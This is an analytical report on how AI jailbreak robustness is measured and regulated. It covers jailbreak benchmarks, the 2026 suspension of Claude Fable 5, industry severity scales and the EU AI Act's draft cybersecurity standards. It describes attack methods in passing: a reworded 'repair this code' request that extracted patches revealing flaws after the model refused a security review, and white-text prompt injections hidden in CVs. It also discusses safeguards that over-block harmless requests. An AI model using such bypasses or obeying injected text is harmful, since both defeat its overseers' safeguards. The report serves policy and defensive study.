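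GPT-5.5 illustrates the difference. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest set of safeguards to date. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version. When FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5, it found no universal jailbreak in any domain. This could mean that the updates worked, or that UK AISI's experts could find something that fixed combinations miss.

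The standard also doesn't measure how often a system refuses harmless requests, whereas face recognition tests measure how often genuine users are rejected. A system that refused to discuss chemistry at all would pass the chemical part. Anthropic's system correctly blocked all the plain harmful requests before Claude Fable 5 began to answer, but FAR.AI didn't measure how many harmless questions it blocks. A government would need to add a test for this before making the standard a legal requirement.

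### Adaptation, ageing and money

The table compares the four measures on points that matter to anyone who wants to base a rule on them.

| Measure | Does the attacker adapt? | Could a developer train to the test? | What makes the figure out of date? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, Resilience Gap | No | Yes, the plain requests are public and the tactics well known | New tactics and new models | An industry association |
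| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Not stated | Yes, if the attacks come from a fixed collection | New models and contest attacks | Gray Swan, which also tests privately for developers |
| UK AISI, expert hours | Yes | Hardly, because the experts can change their approach | A published or automated attack | The British government |
| FAR.AI, dollars | No | Yes, and FAR.AI wants them to | New models, new techniques and price changes | FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also tests for developers |

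Training to the test can be useful. If developers block all 67 of FAR.AI's techniques and their combinations, casual attackers lose their easiest options. But buyers will then learn less from the leaderboard about the remaining differences between models, and FAR.AI will have to add harder attacks, as it plans to do. Expert hours are the hardest measure for developers to train for, but also the hardest for another laboratory to reproduce. The points that evaluators give to attacks on face-recognition systems are hard to reproduce too, because both measures depend on finding skilled people.

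All four figures go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and by December Gray Swan was testing Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2. Figures in dollars also depend on the price of using the model. If a developer halved that price, the estimated cost of a jailbreak would also halve, even though the safeguards were just as strong.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it works for the companies it ranks. Employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-wrote the paper on its earlier contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but its model still came last on prompt injection.

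UK AISI is funded by the government but depends on AI companies for access, because its work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government funding at £360 million. UK AISI's trends report doesn't name the systems that took ten minutes and seven hours to jailbreak, so a buyer can't use the figures to choose between products. MLCommons' results have the same limitation, since it tests only open-weight models and publishes the results anonymously. FAR.AI can name the models because it tests them through the same paid interface as any customer, but it has only a customer's access. A regulator who wanted both named results and deeper access would probably need a legal right to demand them.

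## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, because of a single reported jailbreak, and its developer, Anthropic, had to switch it off worldwide. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no agreed scale for rating it. The industry has since drafted two.

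### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work under the Project Glasswing programme.

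Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the model refused to review a program for security problems but wrote patches when the researchers asked it to repair the program. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the patches to learn where the flaws were.

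On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to deny every foreign national access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

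Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, while the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 was the less protected version, but the government could name everyone who would get it. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

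### An export licence as a safety measure

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

The letter's legal basis is doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets an answer, since the model stays where it is. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) considers the worldwide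 requirement unprecedented, though it thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's concern some factual basis.

The letter also gave Anthropic no stated test to pass, since by the company's account it contained no details of the security concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, carries out such evaluations. He also said that the other departments that review export licences didn't have to approve the letter.

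### Was the jailbreak serious?

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that because Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a dangerous cyberweapon that needed regulation, it could hardly dismiss "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" (New Kerala, 2026).

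Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of these vulnerabilities, and every other model Anthropic tried could do this too, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

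Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, wrote that defenders need this kind of help. About 100 security professionals, some of them from Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models were already finding bugs and writing working exploits.

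Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's test, but weaker evidence of what the technique can unlock. The researchers used code with known flaws that Anthropic called relatively simple, so it's unsurprising that weaker models found them too. To learn whether the reworded request unlocked abilities that those models lack, a tester would have to try it on flaws they miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test.

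Sacks's argument has a similar weakness. He inferred the danger from what Mythos can do, but by Moussouris's account the jailbreak didn't unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, combining several flaws into an attack without human help. He also judged the jailbreak differently from Anthropic, which compared the jailbroken model with the other tools an attacker could get. Sacks cared that someone had got past the barrier between a public product and a dangerous one.

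The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House didn't raise this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion contributed to the order, even a perfect severity scale wouldn't have settled the dispute.

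They also disagreed about whether the flaw could be fixed. Moussouris thought any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so she was at least partly right. The 99% figure comes from a static test, because it covers only one known technique. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

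### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic published a draft scale within days of Fable 5's return, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. It had begun the work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic proposes that evaluators score each one on four axes:

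- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
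- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

The sum of the scores determines the jailbreak's level, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

Evaluators may raise the level after calculating it, but may not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because an attacker could combine it with other jailbreaks. This rule stops a company from arguing for a lower rating after the calculation, but not from giving low scores to begin with. Allowing only increases also makes sense because a demonstration shows only the least that a technique can do.

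By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero and therefore get level 0, even though it took one simple request and newspapers around the world had described it. The scale uses the same criterion that Anthropic used in its dispute with Sacks. An evaluator who agreed with Moussouris that the technique had no good fix might want to raise the level, but it's unclear whether the draft allows this once a capability gain of zero has ended the scoring.

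### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems, so it would get a more serious rating.

Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, Log4Shell. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak gets level 0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the rating changed because other tools can now find the flaw.

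On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak counts for less once attackers can get the same help from another model, although publishing the technique still raises the jailbreak's score for discoverability. In the points system for face recognition, by contrast, an attack counts more heavily against a product when new tools make it easier.

This moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, because withdrawing one model does little good if an attacker can get the same result from another. But it would be a bad pass mark, because companies' ratings could improve even though attackers were better off. If one careless company released an equally capable model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of all the other models could drop to level 0 as soon as that model was widely available.

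### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyberattacks. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members. The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

The new framework is close to Anthropic's draft. Evaluators again score four things, this time from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up the severity of a jailbreak, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The table compares the framework with the draft, using the description in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

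| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating | Level 0 to level 4 | Low to critical |
| Role of capability gain | A zero ends the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
| Highest capability gain | Matches experts or greatly speeds them up | Matches the same kind of model without safeguards |
| Lowest score for discovery | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure |

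The forum's baseline also changes. For example, criminals already sell attacks that flood a website with traffic until it fails, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do the same gains an attacker nothing unless the model does it better than those services. The forum adds that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it under their ordinary policies.

The most useful change is to the definition of the highest score for capability gain. An evaluator can apply the forum's definition by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to a version without safeguards, then comparing the results, rather than having to judge whether a jailbreak "greatly speeds up" experts. UK AISI makes a similar comparison when it decides whether a jailbreak is universal. However, outsiders rarely have access to the version without safeguards.

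### Government tests of hacking ability

The US government's voluntary testing framework doesn't seem to use a jailbreak scale. President Trump ordered it on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, and the White House completed it by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes assessments of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. These assessments measure the capability that safeguards are meant to restrict, whereas a jailbreak scale rates a way around the safeguards. The forum's framework didn't exist until November, so in August the government could at most have used Anthropic's draft, which was then a month old.

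Under the executive order, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't provide this access. So the tests are voluntary, but a developer that skips them risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Jailbreaks that nobody has found yet

Both industry scales rate a jailbreak that somebody has already found. They don't measure how many others exist or how hard the next one will be to find. Even the score for discovery applies to a single technique.

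Suppose researchers spend six months on one model and find a single jailbreak at level 3, then spend an afternoon on another and find ten at level 1. The ratings make the first model look worse, although it was far harder to break. A third model that nobody has tested would look best, because it has no rated jailbreaks. To compare the models' robustness, a buyer would need something like FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

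A regulator can't realistically require that no jailbreaks remain. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But the proof doesn't establish whether finding a successful prompt takes ten minutes or ten years.

### What happened to software scores

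Both scales are modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Software makers, security teams and regulators have used it as a common scale for nearly two decades. The company 0din had already copied the idea for jailbreaks in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing a broader score for flaws in AI systems.

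CVSS has worked less well as a guide to what to repair first. It describes how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it, whether attackers can reach the affected machine, or what the machine is for. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A newer score, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

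For years, the US government used CVSS scores to set deadlines for federal agencies to repair their software. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, has now replaced those deadlines with a decision procedure called SSVC. A law that required a company to withdraw a model whenever someone found a level 3 jailbreak would probably repeat the mistake of basing a mandatory response on a severity rating alone.

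The jailbreak scales avoid some of CVSS's faults because they measure how easily attackers can get and use a technique and what they would gain. But they take little account of where the model is running. The same jailbreak might make a shop's chatbot write something embarrassing, or give an attacker control of an agent that can change a company's computer systems. According to Kumari, Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

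### Companies that rate themselves

Companies whose own models would be rated, or organisations that represent those companies, wrote both scales. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) notes that developers already grade the jailbreaks that outsiders report, often by criteria they don't publish. Developers also like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate what the testers found. Techzine warns that if Anthropic lays the groundwork for the whole industry's rules, the leading companies could shape regulation to suit themselves.

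On the discovery axis in Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A company could therefore lower a jailbreak's rating by binding its discoverer to a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, but others may find the same technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that OpenAI and Anthropic make researchers in their bounty programmes sign broad agreements of this kind. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't require one and lets researchers publish once they have settled the timing with the company.

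Still, there are good reasons for the companies to write the first draft. They receive many of the reports, know how their safeguards work, and can test a jailbreak against a version of the model without those safeguards. The government hadn't offered a scale, and the companies needed one quickly because another letter could arrive at any time. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's initiative and want other developers to join it.

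Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to maintain the scale, though Resilient Cyber's author helped to found OWASP's scoring project. An independent maintainer would help, but who applies the scale probably matters more than who wrote it, because anyone can criticise a published definition of capability gain, but outsiders can't see the tests that determine a particular jailbreak's score.

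Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish statistics after a fix. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Gleave's own organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and might gain work from such a system, but the proposal addresses a gap. In June, Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, the company it reported, Anthropic had chosen the outside reviewer, and the government didn't publish its evaluation with the letter. A clearinghouse could have tested the technique on harder code and told both sides whether the jailbroken model found anything that other models couldn't.

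## The EU AI Act's robustness requirement and its draft standards

When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, it did not state a test for Anthropic to pass. Developers of high-risk systems in the EU can at least read their duties in advance in Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level" of robustness. But the European standards meant to define that level are unfinished.

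High-risk systems include those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit decisions, exam marking and border control, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products such as lifts. Job applicants, for example, have a reason to deceive a program that ranks CVs for an employer. An applicant might add white text on a white page telling the program to rank him first.

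### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 places the main duty on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design the system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. Article 8 adds that they must take into account the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

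Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It sets no deadline, doesn't require providers to use the benchmarks, and doesn't mention cybersecurity by name.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics for it, in the instructions for use. The CV program's provider might declare that the program agrees with experienced recruiters 84% of the time. Declaring 60% would also satisfy this paragraph, though perhaps not paragraph 1. The article has no matching sentence about robustness or cybersecurity.

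Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Read literally, this is stricter than "appropriate". For the CV program, the problem might be a badly scanned page or an unusual layout. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also limit the risk that its own biased outputs will distort what it learns next.

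Paragraph 5 deals with attacks, including the applicant's hidden line. A system must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

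In the Act, "robustness" mostly means coping with accidents, while protection against attackers comes under "cybersecurity". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches paragraph 4 with what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. A provider could therefore correctly report excellent robustness, in the Act's sense, for scanned pages and unusual layouts without having tried a single attack.

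Paragraph 5 also leaves unclear how far it covers jailbreaks. A prompt injection plainly comes from a third party, but an employee who jailbreaks the company's own system may be fully authorised to use it. A court might still count the employee as unauthorised once they go beyond the permitted use.

### Where the Act requires a number

Article 13 covers the instructions that a provider gives to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The instructions must include the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that a deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. This fills part of the gap in Article 15(3). However, Article 13 mentions metrics only for accuracy, so a provider might describe the level of cybersecurity in words and argue that this was enough.

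Annex IV lists the required contents of the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities and doesn't have to show to customers. The documentation includes the metrics for robustness, an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system, a description of the cybersecurity measures, and test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose, but it lets the providers choose them.

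| Provision | What it requires | Does it require a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9(8) | Tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance | Yes, but the provider chooses it |
| Article 13(3) | The tested level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in the instructions | For accuracy; unclear for the other two |
| Article 15(1) | An appropriate level of all three | No |
| Article 15(3) | The level of accuracy and its metrics, in the instructions | Yes, but with no minimum |
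| Article 15(4) | Resilience to errors and faults | No |
| Article 15(5) | Resilience against attackers | No |
| Annex IV | Metrics for robustness, test logs and signed reports | Yes, but with no minimum |

Suppose the CV program's provider decides in advance that at most 20% of hidden instructions may succeed. The provider tests the program with 500 instructions from a public collection, and 60 (12%) succeed. The program passes, and the provider files the report. An authority could object that 20% is too lenient for a system that affects people's careers, or that testing with old attacks from a public collection proves little. But it would have to base either objection on the word "appropriate".

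Article 15 demands a result, as a performance requirement does, so a provider with perfect documentation can still break the law if its system is too easy to attack. But because the Act does not specify how to measure robustness or what level is required, an authority will find it much easier to check the provider's process than the result.

### Who decides whether a system complies

Harmonised standards should make the duty more definite. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard after publication and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. Following a cited standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption.

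For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, credit and exams, the provider assesses its own system. It checks its quality management, design process and documentation against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, without having to get an outside laboratory to attack the system first.

Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people in a crowd by their faces, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute for them. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved. A weak standard could therefore do harm by letting these providers avoid an outside assessment. AI in regulated products goes through the usual assessment for the product.

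Authorities can still investigate a system once it is on the market. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A provider facing a fine this large has good reason to want a definite standard, even a demanding one.

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those for the listed uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament adopted its position on this law on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU (2026) made its decision on 29 June. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

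### prEN 18282, the draft on attackers

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). CENELEC is CEN's sister organisation for electrical engineering, and the two run a joint committee on AI. In May 2026 they sent the draft out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote.

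According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. An objective criterion doesn't have to set a required level of performance. For example, an auditor could check whether at least 95% of hidden instructions fail, or whether somebody who didn't build the defence has attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Both criteria are objective, but only the first specifies how well the system must resist.

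The draft's introduction is more cautious than its scope section. It says nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and the draft's measures don't guarantee protection against every attack. This fairly describes the state of the field, and a standard that offered a guarantee would be less trustworthy.

The introduction also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. Some such flexibility seems necessary. A standard written in early 2018 that required thermometer encoding for image classifiers would have obliged manufacturers to install a defence that attackers broke the same year. But in most cases the provider both writes the justification and decides whether it is good enough, and an authority may not read it until years later, if ever.

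The most important clauses for a tester come near the end. Clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing, including how to identify the relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. Neither is in the free sample, which ends partway through the definitions. The German standards institute, DIN, sells the full draft for at least €149.80 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), so people outside the standards bodies have to buy it to learn whether clause 11.9 specifies a figure.

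The contents list shows that all of clause 11.5 fits on two pages, along with parts of other clauses. The acceptance criteria share a single page with two other kinds of test and the start of the documentation rules, so they can hardly be more than a few paragraphs long. That is too short to set separate pass marks for recruitment, credit, border control and the other uses. The clause probably requires providers to set and justify their own criteria, much as the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 does, but this is a guess based on its length.

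The clause on the attacker's knowledge could matter more than the acceptance criteria. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested worked well only against an attacker who didn't know about it. If the clause requires providers to assume a fully informed attacker, as Kerckhoffs's principle implies, it will rule out many misleading results. Providers who are free to choose could assume an attacker who doesn't know about their defenses.

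The free sample of the draft includes its definitions of attacks, one of which is worryingly narrow. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected one. An applicant who wants to fool the CV program has no reason to keep his changes small, since he writes the whole document. The draft defines "model evasion" more broadly, as any attack that can alter the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A tester could cite the narrower definition to justify testing only small changes, though a careful one would use the broader definition.

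The definitions are better on language models. They distinguish indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's instructions are in material that the system processes, from direct prompt injection, where the attacker types them in. The direct kind seems to include jailbreaks, so the draft may cover attacks by users, even though its introduction repeats the Act's phrase about unauthorised third parties. The clause on threats specific to generative models is about a page long at most.

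### After the enquiry

The enquiry in Germany ended on 15 July 2026. CEN and CENELEC don't appear to have published the overall result. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed the draft as under development in July. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the final standard on 12 January 2027. This would leave the Commission less than eleven months to review and cite it before the duties for the listed uses begin.

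The draft might not improve much after a yes vote in the enquiry. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their AI standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that after a positive enquiry they can skip the final vote and leave all comments to the next version, a measure they call exceptional and temporary. If they use it for prEN 18282, a country that voted yes but asked for stronger adversarial testing will have to wait for the second edition.

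A draft standard can still be published after a no vote. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee revised it, a further vote closed on 11 June, and Luxembourg's list shows it as published in July. But CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence*, marks it "Not Harmonized", so it didn't yet give a presumption of conformity.

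The standard on accuracy and robustness, which would cover paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 15, is much further behind. In February 2026 one draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both subjects. ETUC, the trade union confederation that produces the newsletter, reported that the working group had finished its version and was about to send it to the Commission before the enquiry. By July, Luxembourg's list used the number 18229-2 for a draft on transparency and included no part on accuracy or robustness.

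The committee appears to have removed accuracy and robustness from the earlier text and started again. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a new project, "Part 5: Robustness", which began on 4 August 2026. DIN also lists "Part 4: Accuracy" with the same start date. Neither project has a public draft. The committee's working documents are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what was wrong with the earlier text.

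Part 5 is unlikely to be ready in time. The committee has just under sixteen months from the start of the project to the deadline of 2 December 2027. prEN 18282 is scheduled to take eight months from the start of its enquiry to publication, and it entered the enquiry more than eight months late. If Part 5 also takes eight months from enquiry to publication, its draft would have to be finished by early April 2027 for CEN and CENELEC to publish it by the deadline, and the Commission would have no time to review it.

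The legal duty will apply with or without a standard. Providers can follow international standards such as ISO/IEC 24029 or national advice, but neither gives them a presumption of conformity. For example, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the harmonised standards are ready. It still refers to prEN 18229-2 by its old title. The Commission may also adopt its own rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption as a harmonised standard.

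### Should each use have its own standard?

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a general standard on robustness can be specific enough. They argue that robustness depends on which aspect of a system's performance has to stay stable, which disturbances the system has to withstand and where it operates, so it isn't a fixed property of the system. For the CV program, the ranking has to stay stable when an applicant rewords a sentence or hides an instruction. For a program that controls the pressure in a water network, the output has to stay within safe limits when a sensor fails or somebody sends false readings, so neither program's test would work for the other.

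They propose a general standard for terms and principles, and more detailed standards for particular sectors. They also want a shared collection of test methods, where providers could add new methods and report what they had learned. It could change faster than a formal standard, which matters when attackers change their methods within weeks.

The committees have begun to specialise their work on accuracy, with one project on evaluation methods for computer vision and another for language processing, but robustness has a single general part. If anything, robustness needs specialised work more, because the right robustness test varies more from one use to another than the right accuracy test does. A tester who knows what a system is for can usually get a fair sample of ordinary inputs, but to test it against attackers he also needs a threat model for that particular use.

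Sector standards would take even longer to write, though, and the committee is already struggling to produce one general text. The companies with the most knowledge of a sector also have the most to lose from a strict test, and they could dominate a small working group. The proposal makes more sense as a long-term plan than as a way to meet the December 2027 deadline.

### A threshold that the provider declares

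Paul and Nandy suggest a way to get a number without waiting for the standards. They describe a set of 43 automatic checks for AI systems based on language models, which run each time a developer releases an update. The checks on robustness attack the system with a collection of prompt injections, jailbreaks and deceptive questions. They then compare the share of attacks it withstands with a minimum, which Paul and Nandy calculate as

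$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max\big(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta\big).$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the level of robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop from that level that the provider declares tolerable. The floor, $\tau_{\text{floor}}$, comes from an outside source, such as a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The software records all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can see where the minimum came from and dispute it.

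Suppose several firms sell the same CV program, and in the same test it withstands 80% of attacks. The table shows how the result depends on what each firm declares.

| Floor | Level the firm claimed | Tolerated drop | Minimum | Result at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 5 points | 90% | Fails |
| 60% | 75% | 5 points | 70% | Passes |
| 60% | 95% | 25 points | 70% | Passes |
| 85% | 95% | 5 points | 90% | Fails |
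| 85% | 75% | 5 points | 85% | Fails |
| 85% | 95% | 25 points | 85% | Fails |

With the floor at 60%, the firm that promised 95% fails, and the firm that promised only 75% passes with the same product. Each point that a firm takes off its claim, or adds to its tolerated drop, lowers the minimum by one point until the minimum reaches the floor. With the floor at 85%, promising less no longer helps. Since firms can lower the minimum to the floor, the formula is only as strict as the floor, which the Act doesn't specify.

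Article 13 gives firms some reason not to claim too little, because they have to tell deployers what level of robustness to expect. An employer choosing between claims of 95% and 75% would presumably prefer the higher. An authority could use this incentive by requiring the claim in the formula to match the one in the instructions. But the employer can compare the two figures only if both firms used the same attacks, and the Act doesn't require that.

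A firm can also pass by adding old attacks that its program already withstands, which raises its average. Adding printed photographs to a test of a face-recognition product would raise its score in the same way. But Paul and Nandy require a separate result for each class of attack, and a standard could apply the minimum to every class, as the FIDO Alliance does.

Their own trial of the safety filter in a program that writes marketing texts shows how much the classes can differ. The filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of 150 misleading claims that were technically true. The provider could accurately have claimed a level of either 99% or 66%.

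A suitable floor is hard to find. Paul and Nandy name HELM, a broad benchmark of language models, as a possible source. But HELM's robustness tests mostly use harmless changes such as typing errors, so they don't measure much about resistance to attackers. A floor could instead be tied to the best published result in resisting attacks. When somebody finds a better attack, however, the best measured robustness goes down, as it did for thermometer encoding. The floor would then fall too, and the law would require less just as attackers became more dangerous. If the floor stayed where it was, perhaps no product could reach it. A regulator might have to accept that for a while, at least for uses where people could do without the system.

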